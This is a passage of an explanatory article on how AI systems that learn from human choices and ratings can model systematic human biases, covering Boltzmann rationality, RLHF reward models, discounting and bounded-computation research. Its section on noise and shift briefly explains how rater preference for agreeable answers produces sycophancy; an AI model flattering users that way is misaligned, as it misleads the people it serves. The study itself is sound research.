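# Modelling Systematic Human Biases in AI Systems That Learn from or Assist People

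## What is a systematic bias, and why does it trouble a machine that learns from people?

A systematic bias is a pattern of judgments or choices that depart from what would make sense given a person's own goals and information. Unlike noise, the random variation in people's choices, it does not average out over many choices. For example, a person who always underestimates how long a job will take is biased, but their estimates would be merely noisy if they were too long as often as too short. Biases matter in artificial intelligence because many AI systems infer what people want from their choices, and a system that interprets an error as a preference will then act on the error.

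An AI system can depend on human choices in three main ways. It may learn from behaviour, as when a driving system infers from recorded trips how much drivers value speed against comfort. Developers may train it on people's ratings or comparisons of its outputs, as they do with chatbots. Or it may advise someone who makes the decision, such as a doctor with an automated risk score, and that person's bias affects how they read and use the advice. The same bias can matter in all three cases. A person who overestimates vivid dangers may drive a long way round to avoid one, prefer the chatbot answer that dwells on it, and discount a reassuring forecast.

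### Bounded rationality and predictable error

In 1955 the American social scientist Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, described the "economic man" of traditional theory, an imaginary person who knows the options well, has stable preferences, and can calculate which option is best. Simon wanted to replace him with a chooser who has the information and computing power that real organisms have. He named this idea bounded rationality in 1957, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Bounded Rationality*. One of his examples was chess, in which a player who relied on exhaustive calculation would have to evaluate more positions than there are molecules in the universe. Simon suggested that people instead "satisfice", meaning that they look through the options until they find one that is good enough.

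Simon's account explains why people fall short of the best choice. In *Judgment under uncertainty*, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1974) showed that these shortfalls run in predictable directions. In their opening example, people judge an object's distance partly by how sharply they see it. This rule is sensible, since distant objects do look less sharp, but it makes people overestimate distances in poor visibility and underestimate them on a clear day.

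People's judgements of probability err systematically. In one experiment, subjects read short personality sketches and estimated the chance that each described an engineer rather than a lawyer. The experimenters told some subjects that the sketches came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told others the reverse. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of "engineer" should have been 5.44 times higher among subjects who believed that engineers were the majority, but both groups gave essentially the same answers. Even when a sketch was written to be uninformative, describing an able and well-liked man of 30, both groups estimated the chance at one half. Adding a thousand more subjects would not have moved the average closer to the right figure.

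The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objects that this line of research counts every bias as an error, although some biases serve people well in the environments where they live. Kahneman and Tversky replied that the disagreement was about terminology. But it has practical consequences for an AI system, because the system's designers have to decide which biases to correct and which to respect.

### Rewards, policies and the Boltzmann model

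To learn from choices, a machine needs a mathematical account of what a choice is. The usual setting is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(x′ | x, y) of reaching state x′ after action y in state x, a reward function r(x, y), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The reward function says numerically how good each outcome is for the person. A policy, π(y | x), gives the probability of each action in each state, and reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward:

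E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(xₜ, yₜ) ]

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a language model's prompt serves as the state and its response as the action. Many methods simplify further by treating each prompt as a separate one-step problem.

Inverse reinforcement learning runs this backwards. It starts from behaviour and infers the reward function behind it. For that it needs an assumption about the planner, the process that turns a person's rewards into actions. Perfect planning is too strict an assumption, because a single slip would then rule out the true reward function altogether. Most researchers therefore assume Boltzmann rationality, under which the probability of choosing an option c rises exponentially with its reward:

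P(c) = exp(β·r(c)) / Σ exp(β·r(c′))

The sum runs over every option c′ the person could have chosen. When an action has later consequences, its long-run value, usually written Q, replaces r. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly rewards influence choices. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows without limit the person always picks the best option. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that researchers often leave β out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or fix it by rule of thumb.

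The formula covers a wide range of behaviour. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat a demonstration as a choice among everything the person could have shown, and switching a robot off as a choice against letting it run. They also derive the formula from an assumption much like Simon's, that a person's choices come, on average, within some margin of the best reward and are otherwise as random as possible. A wider margin means a lower β. The model therefore allows for people who fall short of the best reward, but not for people who lean in one direction, because two options with equal reward always have an equal chance of being chosen.

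### From comparisons to a chatbot

When the choice is between just two options, the Boltzmann formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952 to rank items from paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

In other words, the log-odds of preferring A equal the difference in reward, with β absorbed into the scale of the rewards. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare this to chess ratings, where the gap in Elo points between two players predicts how often one beats the other. They used the model to train simulated robots and Atari-playing agents from people's comparisons of video clips one or two seconds long. They also allowed for human error by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers uniformly at random. This caps the predicted probability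 that a person prefers the better clip at 95%, but the random answers still favour neither clip.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, carries the method over to language models. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the version that became standard, which they used to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into a model called InstructGPT. It has three stages:

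1. People write good responses to sample prompts, and developers train the language model to imitate them. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for this and used some 13,000 prompts.
2. People compare responses that the model has produced. Each contractor ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt, across 33,000 prompts. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to give the preferred response in each pair the higher score, by minimising −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).
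3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce responses that score well on the reward model, with a penalty for straying too far from the model that came out of the first stage.

In symbols, the third stage maximises

E[r(x, y)] − τ·KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where KL measures how far the new policy π lies from the earlier one, π_ref, and τ sets the weight of the penalty.

Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger. A separate group of contractors, who produced no training data, preferred InstructGPT's answers at about the same rate. This is good evidence that the model had not just learned the quirks of a few individuals, but much weaker evidence against a bias that both groups shared, because that bias would have shaped both the training data and the test. Ouyang and colleagues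 write that the training procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group of people, mostly their contractors and researchers.

### Noise and shift

One extra term in the Bradley–Terry model separates noise from bias. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, writes the log-odds that a person prefers one answer to another as

log-odds = η + βΔ

Δ is the true difference in reward, which the person would see after taking in all the relevant information. Noise lowers β, so the true difference has less effect. A bias can add a shift η towards one answer regardless of Δ, such as a liking for long answers or for a familiar format.

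Take two answers, one of them better by Δ = 1. The table gives the share of comparisons that the better answer wins.

| β | η | Better answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 62% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | −1 | 50% |
| 1 | −2 | 27% |

With no shift, the better answer wins 73% of the time. Noise pulls that figure towards 50% but never below it. As long as β is above zero and the same for every pair, a learner with enough comparisons will still rank the answers correctly. When β is small, halving it roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed. A shift of −2 towards the worse answer cuts the better answer's win rate to 27%, and more data then makes the learner more confident in the wrong ranking. The true difference in reward is +1, but after 100 comparisons a Bradley–Terry learner will typically estimate it at about −1, with a standard error of 0.23. After 10,000 comparisons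 the estimate is still about −1, but the standard error has shrunk to 0.02.

The two 50% rows show another problem, which is that a rater who guesses and a rater whose bias exactly cancels a real difference produce identical records.

A systematic bias may not show up as a poor fit to the data, either. Suppose raters like a certain format, which adds a fixed bonus to every answer that has it. Xing shows that Bradley–Terry scores then fit the data perfectly. Each learned score is the true reward, scaled by β, plus the bonus, so a worse answer outranks a better one whenever its advantage in bonus exceeds the scaled difference in reward. If raters favour answers that agree with the user, the bonus goes to agreement, and the result is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) examines how raters' tastes affect the learned reward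 in this way.

Checking that raters agree with one another does not help much either. Two independent raters who each pick the better answer 73% of the time will agree on about 61% of comparisons. Two raters who each pick it 27% of the time will also agree on about 61%. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make the general point. Errors that are independent and centred on a stable preference fade as labels accumulate, whereas a persistent push in one direction survives, even if every rater works alone. (The particular push that interests them, from stressful working conditions, is still a hypothesis.)

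Whether a bias survives also depends on how the data are collected. Suppose a rater strongly favours whichever answer appears first, with η = 2. If the better answer always appears second, it wins 27% of the time, as before. If a coin toss decides the order, it wins 95% of the time when it appears first and 27% when it appears second, or 61% overall. The rater is just as biased, but the bias now acts as noise in the data, and the learner ranks the answers correctly. A preference for a property of the answer itself, such as greater length, can't be randomised away like this.

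### Stereotypes, and biases that are not simple shifts

Social biases enter by the same routes. In an example from Tversky and Kahneman, people judge how likely a shy, tidy man with a passion for detail is to be a librarian by how closely he fits the stereotype, and ignore the fact that farmers are far more numerous. A manager who judges job applicants this way produces a record of hiring decisions in which some group does worse at equal merit. For a system that learns from the record, this is a negative η for that group. If the system only advises, the manager can reintroduce the stereotype by accepting low scores for one group and overriding them for another. Ratings of text show similar patterns. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk review earlier findings that annotators' beliefs and identities influence which texts they label as toxic, and that language datasets align best with the views of Western,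 white, college-educated and younger people. Some of these people may endorse their judgements, in which case the pattern is not a departure from their own goals, but the learner still inherits it.

Many biases are harder to specify than a constant push towards one answer. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway. A system that took this behaviour at face value might conclude that the student enjoys losing sleep over deadlines and then missing them. Treating the behaviour as noise would still leave the student's goal unclear, because random error is equally likely in either direction. The student may have underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner, or overestimated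 it and wanted to finish even later. To tell which, the system needs a description of how the student plans, including whether the student tends to underestimate or overestimate the work.

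## How can a bias be written into a mathematical model of choice?

A model of how someone plans has to include what they expect to happen, how much each outcome matters to them and how far ahead they look. The Bellman equation, the standard description of ideal planning in a Markov decision process, has a separate term for each of these. Researchers can therefore represent many biases by changing only one term.

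### The Bellman equation

For a person in state x choosing among actions y, the equation is

V(x) = max_y Σ_x′ P(x′ | x, y) · [ r(x, y, x′) + γ·V(x′) ]

V(x), the value of a state, is the total discounted reward the person can expect from that state onwards if they choose well. Inside the brackets, the reward r may now depend on the state x′ the person reaches, and γ·V(x′) is the discounted value of everything after that. The sum averages over the states the action might lead to, which gives the action's long-run value, Q(x, y). The maximum then picks the action with the highest Q.

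Because V appears on both sides of the equation, the usual way to solve it is to start with a guess of zero for every state, compute the right-hand side, and repeat with the result as the next guess. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that each round shrinks the gap between any two guesses by at least a factor of γ, so the guesses converge to a single solution. After h rounds, the values include rewards from only the next h steps.

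### Changing one term at a time

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) catalogues biases in this way to measure how each one affects reward inference. In the table, V is the value of the next state.

| Term changed | Bias | What replaces the term |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | Noise | An average of the actions' Q-values, each weighted in proportion to exp(β·Q) |
| Transition probabilities | Illusion of control | Pⁿ, rescaled to add up to 1 |
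| Transition probabilities | Optimism or pessimism | P·exp(ω·[r + γV]), rescaled to add up to 1 |
| Reward | Loss aversion | log(1 + r) for a gain, −c·log(1 − r) for a loss (r below zero) |
| Sum of present and future reward | Attention to peaks | The larger of r and (1 − α)r + αV |
| Discounting | Myopia | A smaller γ, or only h rounds of the calculation |
| Discounting | Hyperbolic discounting | (r + V)/(1 + kV) |

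For example, the formulas can be applied to a bet that wins 10 with probability 0.6 and loses 10 with probability 0.4. Taking the bet has an expected value of 2 and declining it is worth 0, so an unbiased person takes it.

**Noise.** With β = 1, the person bets 88% of the time. The value of being offered the bet falls from 2 to 1.76, because the person plans knowing they sometimes slip. Economists often interpret the same choice probabilities differently. In the models that Rawat and Rust survey, people always pick the best option, and their choices look random only because an outside observer can't see everything that affects their reward. Under that interpretation, declining the bet 12% of the time isn't a mistake, so a low β doesn't by itself show that people err.

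**Illusion of control.** People often overestimate how far they can control chance events. With n = 2, a person perceives a 60% chance of winning as 69% and a 40% chance as 31%. As n grows, the person gets closer to treating the most likely outcome as certain, whether it is good or bad.

**Optimism and pessimism** distort the perceived probability of an outcome according to how good it is. With ω = 0.1 the person sees a 92% chance of winning, and with ω = −0.1 they see a 17% chance, which is low enough that they refuse. The graduate student who always expects to finish a paper early would have a positive ω.

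**Loss aversion.** With c = 2, losses weigh twice as much as gains of the same size. The bet is then worth 0.6 × 2.40 − 0.4 × 2 × 2.40 = −0.48, so the person refuses it, as they would for any c above 1.5. The logarithm also makes the person less sensitive to scale, so a gain of 100 counts for less than twice as much as a gain of 10.

Chan and colleagues adapted this formula from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of choice under risk, which also allows people to distort the probabilities. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, write the fuller version as a choice rule in which the probability of picking a gamble is proportional to

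exp( Σᵢ w(pᵢ)·u(oᵢ) )

where oᵢ is an outcome, pᵢ its stated probability, u its subjective value and w the weight that people give to that probability.

Chan and colleagues note that a person with distorted rewards behaves exactly like an unbiased person who has those rewards. When a bias is modelled as a change to the reward term, we therefore can't tell from the equation whether someone who refuses the bet is overreacting to the loss or minds losing more than most people do.

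**Attention to peaks.** People sometimes judge an experience by its most intense moment and neglect how long it lasted. Suppose the three days of one holiday are worth 5 each, and those of another are worth 0, 8 and 0. Ignoring discounting, the totals are 15 and 8. With α = 1, the person compares the best days, 5 and 8, and picks the second holiday. With α = 0, the person considers only the immediate reward.

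**Myopia** can be modelled as heavy discounting of future rewards or as a short planning horizon, and the two models treat large, distant rewards differently. With a discount factor γ, a reward of 10 that is five steps away is worth 5.9 at γ = 0.9 and 0.3 at γ = 0.5, and a large enough reward would still tempt either person. Someone who looks only three steps ahead gives a reward five steps away no weight, however large it is.

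In each case, the person plans with the altered equation, but the true probabilities and rewards determine the results. An optimist who believes a bet has a 92% chance of winning will still lose four times in ten if the true chance is 60%.

### Preferences that reverse as time passes

Hyperbolic discounting needs more explanation, because it can make people abandon their own plans. Discounting by a constant factor γ is exponential. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward r that is t steps away is worth

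r/(1 + kt)

so value falls steeply over the first few steps and slowly after that. Suppose a person can have a reward of 6 or, one step later, a reward of 10. The table shows how the two compare as the smaller reward approaches, with k = 1 for the hyperbolic case and γ = 0.5 for the exponential one.

| Steps until the smaller reward | Hyperbolic: 6 against 10 | Exponential: 6 against 10 |
|---|---|---|
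| 3 | 1.50 against 2.00 | 0.75 against 0.63 |
| 2 | 2.00 against 2.50 | 1.50 against 1.25 |
| 1 | 3.00 against 3.33 | 3.00 against 2.50 |
| 0 | 6.00 against 5.00 | 6.00 against 5.00 |

The hyperbolic discounter intends to wait for the larger reward until the smaller one is within reach, and then takes the smaller one. The exponential discounter never switches. They prefer the smaller reward throughout, and would prefer the larger one throughout if γ were higher, such as 0.9.

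*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points out that exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces such reversals. In its example, buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the later benefits are worth 30. With k = 1, the whole plan looks worthwhile at the start, since −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. Once the person has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home. A learner that assumes consistent preferences would have to treat the purchase as a mistake or conclude that the person values buying memberships for its own sake.

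The hyperbolic model in Chan and colleagues' catalogue doesn't reproduce this effect. When the only reward is r, t steps away, their formula gives r/(1 + ktr) rather than r/(1 + kt). With k = 1, the reward of 6 has a higher value than the reward of 10 both at close range (6 versus 0.91) and three steps earlier (0.32 versus 0.24). No value of k reverses the order, because the Bellman equation gives each state a single value, whatever distance the person views it from. A model has to take that distance into account to produce reversals.

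### Inferring preferences, beliefs and temptation together

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, do this by adding a delay, d, to the calculation. The expected utility of an action is

EU_d(x, y) = r(x, y)/(1 + kd) + E[ EU_{d+1}(x′, y′) ]

where E averages over what might happen next. When the person actually chooses, d is 0, and the probability of each action is proportional to exp(β·EU₀). The term y′ is the person's forecast of their own next action, and it can be wrong. A naive planner makes the forecast with delay d + 1, as if their future self will weigh the options just as they do now. A sophisticated planner makes it with delay 0, which is how their future self will really choose.

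In an example from Evans and colleagues, people walk to lunch in a small town with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. Alice, a naive planner, takes the shortest route to the café. The route passes a doughnut shop, and when she reaches the door she goes in. Beth has similar preferences but is a sophisticated planner. She foresees what she would do on Alice's route and takes a longer one that avoids the shop.

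The earlier numbers fit this story. Suppose doughnuts are worth 6 and are three steps away, and the café is worth 10 and is one step further. Alice sets out for the café because its discounted value is 2, compared with 1.5 for the doughnuts. At the doughnut shop's door, the doughnuts are worth 6 and the café 5, so she gives in. For Beth, a detour that adds one step gives the café a discounted value of 10/6 = 1.67, which is still above 1.5, so she takes it. If the detour added two steps, the café's value would fall to 1.43, and Beth would head straight for the doughnuts.

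To learn from such walks, Evans and colleagues run the model backwards with Bayes' rule:

P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) · P(θ)

Here θ contains everything unknown about the person, including the reward from each restaurant, their beliefs about which ones are open, the discount rate k, the noise level β, and whether they are a naive discounter, a sophisticated one or not a discounter at all. The researchers start by treating every value in a bounded range as equally likely, then calculate how well each combination explains the observed path.

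From Alice's path, the model infers that she is either naive or extremely erratic. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnuts, because she set out for it, but not by enough to walk past the doughnut shop. If the noodle shop is closed, another explanation for Beth's path is that she wanted noodles and didn't know it was shut. The model allows for both explanations, and the more strongly it assumes that Beth believed the shop was open, the more she must like noodles.

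The inferred preference can contradict a simple count of choices. Over three walks, one person chose doughnuts twice and the café once, and the model gave a probability of 0.59 that they preferred the café. A version without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the café visit as noise.

Evans and colleagues then asked people to interpret the same walks. In one experiment, 120 subjects first saw evidence that the walker liked the café and knew the town. They rated temptation as the best explanation of Alice's path, and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's. In another, 71 subjects wrote their own explanations without seeing that evidence. They mentioned false beliefs and plain preferences more often than temptation, which the model also ranked lower. Of another 50 subjects who saw the three walks, 54% inferred a preference for the café.

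This last result only weakly supports the model. The reported margin of 7 percentage points doesn't rule out an even split, and for 50 people the usual 95% margin would be nearer 14. A split among subjects also differs from one observer's degree of confidence. More fundamentally, the experiments test whether the model reasons as people do about invented walkers, who have no true preferences to recover. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard than human judgement as a priority for later work.

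### Errors that come from limited computation

All these models start with a known bias and write it down. Ho and Griffiths argue that a long list of biases is hard to use in a new situation, because nobody knows in advance which one will dominate. They favour deriving the biases from a common cause, the cost of thinking. This approach, called resource rationality, develops Simon's bounded rationality into a calculation. *Toward a normative theory of (self-)management by goal-setting* (2023) defines the best mental strategy h for a given person and environment as the one that maximises

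E[u(result)] − E[cost of the time and effort that h takes]

over all the strategies that the person's brain can carry out.

For example, suppose a careful comparison of two phone contracts would save someone 10 on average but take effort worth 3, while a rule of thumb would save 8 and take effort worth 0.5. The rule of thumb is better, with a net benefit of 7.5 rather than 7. If the contracts were twice as large and the effort stayed the same, the careful comparison would be better, with a net benefit of 17 rather than 15.5. The theory therefore predicts when the person will stop relying on the rule, which a fixed bias parameter does not.

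Ho and Griffiths describe how the approach accounts for some known patterns. When people can imagine only a few possible outcomes of a decision, concentrating on the extreme ones makes their estimates less variable, though it also biases them. In a study of snack choices, people looked longer at the items they liked more. A model that treats each moment of looking as a measurement with a penalty explains this, because the better items matter most to the final choice. Economists' models of rational inattention similarly penalize more precise information. Such models can also predict how long a decision will take and which facts a person will leave out. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* reports that a model of this kind effectively predicted which subgoals people chose in a large experiment.

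*Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people adjust their effort by measuring how far ahead they plan. Participants were given 90 puzzles on their phones, with 60 seconds for each, and had to trace a path through all the "gems" on a grid without crossing the same point twice. Some puzzles could be solved by always moving to the nearest gem, and others required planning up to eight gems ahead. The study compared each player's path, up to the first time they backtracked, with the paths of eight simulated planners that looked between one and eight gems ahead. The best match was generally the planner with the minimum depth that the puzzle required, whereas a player with a fixed depth would have matched the same planner throughout. The analysis covered only the 65 of 160 recruits who attempted at least 80 puzzles, so it may overstate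 how flexibly less persistent people plan.

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, infer this kind of limit from behaviour. They begin with a weakness of the Boltzmann model. Imagine someone in a maze who prefers exit A to exit B. They go to A when the way is easy to find, but settle for B in another maze where the path to A is just as long but harder to work out. Under the Boltzmann model, the probability of a choice depends only on how good each option really is, so the model predicts the same behaviour in both mazes. Jacob and colleagues instead give each person i a distribution over computation budgets, pᵢ(b), and write the probability of an action as

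P(y | x) = Σ_b pᵢ(b) · π(y | x; r, b)

where π(y | x; r, b) is what a planner with reward function r would do if it had to stop after b steps of search. They use search methods that build each step on the last, so one long search also yields the answers for every shorter budget.

The results were strongest in simulation. The method predicted the moves of artificial maze-walkers, whose budgets ranged from 1 to 20 steps, with 44% accuracy, against 20% for a Boltzmann model, and it recovered the budgets almost perfectly. But Jacob and colleagues had generated those walkers from the same kind of planner that the method assumes. On human data the differences were small. In a game where one player describes a colour and another picks it out, the method was 84.0% accurate, against 83.9% for a Boltzmann version, when the researchers grouped players by skill. When they grouped rounds by difficulty,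 it was 82.7% accurate, against 83.5% for the Boltzmann version. In chess, with players grouped by rating, the method predicted 44.2% of moves, against 43.8% for an established method that varies how players explore the possible moves.

The inferred budgets are more informative than these scores. They rose with a chess player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed per move. An assistant could use such an estimate to distinguish a player who missed a good move from one who didn't want to make it.

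### Several biases at once, in changing strengths

The catalogue alters one term at a time, but Chan and colleagues note that real people show a mixture of biases, including some that nobody has yet described. Combining the formulas is easy, but one bias can hide the effect of another. With c = 2, a loss-averse person refuses the bet described earlier. If they are also slightly optimistic, with ω = 0.1 applied to their distorted rewards, they believe they have a 75% chance of winning. The bet is then worth 0.63 to them, and they accept it, just as an unbiased person would. The biased and unbiased person would choose differently on other bets, so a learner that saw only this choice could predict those other choices badly.

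Describing even choices between simple gambles seems to require more than one formula. Ho and Griffiths review work on a dataset of more than 10,000 pairs of gambles, in which an unconstrained neural network predicted people's choices better than any existing psychological theory. A mixture of the classic theories predicted choices as well as the network and reached high accuracy with much less data. This is evidence that each theory captures part of the behaviour. However, the gambles had stated odds and payoffs, which most everyday decisions lack.

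The strength of a bias also varies with the situation, including how a choice is worded, but the Bellman equation has no term for wording. A patient who hears that 90% of people survive an operation faces the same probabilities and rewards as one who hears that 10% die. Any version of the equation will predict the same decision for both, unless the researcher includes the wording in the state.

Where the variation does follow the state, a model can try to learn it. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, trained several planners that share one reward function but look different distances ahead. A further network then decides, from the current state, how much weight each planner gets:

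P(y | x) = Σ_h p(h | x) · π_h(y | x)

They tested the method on two simulated road tasks, with 52 people crossing a street and 47 overtaking on a highway. On episodes kept out of training, its top prediction matched the person's action 64.7% of the time in the crossing task and 71.8% in the driving task, compared with 54.9% and 62.9% for a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight. Much of the improvement came simply from limiting foresight, since a version with a fixed mixture of depths for each episode reached 61.7% and 67.5%.

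Better prediction doesn't show that the method found what people wanted. A system that copied actions without inferring any reward was even more accurate, at 68.9% and 79.4%. The rewards Kim and colleagues inferred also resembled those from the standard method, with correlations of about 0.75 and 0.86. There were no true rewards to compare them with.

The inferred planning depths suggest that a bias parameter would be hard to carry from one setting to another. Near a vehicle, people crossing the street appeared to plan less far ahead, while drivers appeared to plan further ahead. A single rule such as "danger makes people short-sighted" would therefore have been wrong for one of the two groups. The contrast is tentative, because the estimated shifts for individual drivers agreed poorly between training runs (0.17 to 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement).

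## What does it cost to treat a biased person as merely noisy?

Suppose a person has nine days to write a paper, cares about finishing it, and starts on the last possible day. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans ran two learners on this behaviour. One assumed a rational planner with an unknown amount of noise. After six days of waiting, it was very confident that the paper was worth less to the person than the effort of writing it. When the person did the work, this learner attributed the whole sequence to noise and returned to roughly its original estimate. The other learner, which also allowed for hyperbolic discounting, never became confident that the person didn't care.

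Checking predictions against behaviour may not expose such a mistake. In another of their examples, someone spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A learner that infers the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A learner that infers the real goal could predict all of them, but a small flaw elsewhere in its model could push its accuracy below 99%, and the wrong explanation would then fit the behaviour better.

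Most of the research on the harm these mistakes cause dates from 2021 to 2024. It consists of theorems, simulations and two small studies of real people.

### Simulated people with known rewards

Real people's true rewards are unknown and their biases are mixed together, so Chan and colleagues simulated people with the altered Bellman equations described earlier. They generated 20 random decision problems, each with 10 states and 2 actions. Three of the states carried rewards, each with four possible values, giving 4³ = 64 candidate reward functions. The learner observed 3, 15 or 30 steps of behaviour and used exact Bayesian inference to update its probabilities for the candidates. Because exact inference adds no approximation error, any error came from the behaviour or the learner's model of it.

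The measure of success was log loss, which is −log of the probability that the learner gives to the true reward function. If all 64 candidates start out equally likely, a learner that ignores the behaviour has a log loss of ln 64 = 4.16. A learner that narrows the candidates down to two equally likely ones, including the true one, has a loss of 0.69. A learner that becomes confident in the wrong candidate and gives the true one a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a loss of 6.9, which is worse than if it had ignored the behaviour.

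In the simulations, when the person had a systematic bias and the learner assumed Boltzmann rationality with β = 10, the learner could do worse than if it had kept its prior. Whether the learner used the wrong model mattered far more than which bias the person had.

In a small grid, a person who looks at most four steps ahead walks to a nearby reward because a larger one is too far away for them to notice. This behaviour is likely under a Boltzmann model only if the nearby reward is not much smaller than the distant one, so a learner using that model wrongly infers that the difference is not large.

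In many cases, a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed noise. So did a learner that treated a short planning horizon as heavy discounting, or the reverse. But someone still has to choose which type of bias the learner assumes, because an impossibility theorem rules out inferring both biases and rewards from behaviour without further assumptions.

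### Why biased behaviour can reveal more

For every type of bias they tested except loss aversion, Chan and colleagues found at least one strength at which a learner with a correct model of the person did better than it did with a perfectly rational person. They had expected rational people to be the easiest to learn from. With 30 steps of behaviour, strong optimism (ω = 3.16) was the most informative.

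Ordinary noise can help because the frequency of a person's mistakes reveals how much they care about the choice. Suppose one option is worth θ and the other is worth 0. A rational person always takes the better option, so if they choose the first, we learn only that θ is positive. A noisy person with β = 1 chooses the first option 73% of the time if θ is 1 and 88% of the time if θ is 2.

Biases can help in a similar way, by making people with different rewards behave differently. Chan and colleagues simulated drivers who wanted to merge into a lane with two slower cars while keeping up their speed. Each driver gave speed one of four weights. Those who planned seven steps ahead merged between the two cars whatever the weight. Those who planned only three or five steps ahead did the same if they cared little about speed, but went off the road to overtake the car in front if they cared enough.

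A learner that assigns equal probability to four candidates has a log loss of 1.39. After watching the drivers who planned seven steps ahead, the learner had a loss of 1.38, so it had learned almost nothing. After watching the drivers who planned three steps ahead, its loss was 0.69, equivalent to narrowing the four candidates down to two.

These results show only what is possible, because many strengths of bias made inference worse and the comparison with rational people used the best strength of each bias. One of the most informative settings was n = 0.1 in the formula for the illusion of control. At that value a person perceives a 60% chance as 51%, which is the opposite of exaggerated control. The learner also knew each driver's planning horizon exactly. People who are easy to learn from can still choose badly, as the drivers who left the road did.

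### Measuring the noise instead of assuming it

A designer who can't model a bias can at least estimate how noisy a person appears. Ghosal and colleagues tested this on three kinds of feedback: demonstrations, comparisons between two routes, and decisions about when to stop a robot. In a calibration phase, the person gives feedback according to a reward function the researchers specify. For each kind of feedback, the learner finds the β that makes the person's feedback most probable, then uses it to infer unknown rewards.

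In simulated grid worlds, fitting β worked almost as well as knowing its true value when the people really were Boltzmann-rational. It improved most on the default of β = 1 when their behaviour was very noisy. For biased people, fitting β improved inference from demonstrations by those who were short-sighted or who focused on peak moments, but it didn't help with optimists. Even where it helped, a learner that knew the true bias often did much better.

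Part of the reason is that the best-fitting β for short-sighted people was about the same across reward functions, so a value calibrated on one task also worked for the next. The best-fitting β varied more for optimists. When the optimism was extreme, no reward function combined with Boltzmann noise fitted the behaviour well.

Boltzmann noise closely fitted the behaviour of extremely short-sighted people (γ = 0.1), and β was stable, but the learner that assumed this noise still did worse than one that knew the bias. Many different reward functions fitted the behaviour about equally well.

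If β has to be a guess, a low guess is safer. Under the true reward function, the probability that someone picks an option worth 1 less than the best one is at most e^(−β), which is 37% at β = 1 but 0.7% at β = 5. A learner that assumes β = 5 therefore treats a single mistake as strong evidence against the true reward function. If β is too low, the learner draws conclusions more slowly, but the true reward function remains among the best-fitting ones as long as the person makes no mistakes.

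The noise level also affects whether the learner should ask for a demonstration or a comparison between two routes. Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations were more informative only when β was high. At low β, comparisons were more informative, even when people were equally noisy in both tasks. A demonstration is a choice among everything the person could have done, so a very noisy demonstrator may do many things that reveal little about their goals. In a comparison, the learner can select two routes that differ in a way that matters.

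A study with seven people gave similar results. The researchers told participants which rewards to pursue, so the researchers knew what the learner should infer. They also made the controls for demonstrations slippery. Fitting β helped with demonstrations and did no harm with comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to request. Seven people are too few to show how common any bias is, and the method requires people to act convincingly on goals that aren't their own.

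### How a small modelling error affects the inferred reward

No model of people will be perfect, so it matters whether a nearly correct model yields a nearly correct inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves two theorems on this question, one discouraging and one encouraging.

The discouraging theorem applies when actions vary continuously, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any set of observed actions and any assumed model, a person could behave almost exactly as the model predicts in every situation and still have a very different reward from the one the learner infers. Hong and colleagues construct such a person by adding to the assumed model a strong attraction to the exact actions in the data, which applies only to someone with a particular reward. The attraction covers such narrow intervals that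 it barely changes the person's overall behaviour, but a learner whose model omits it will attribute the actions to some other reward.

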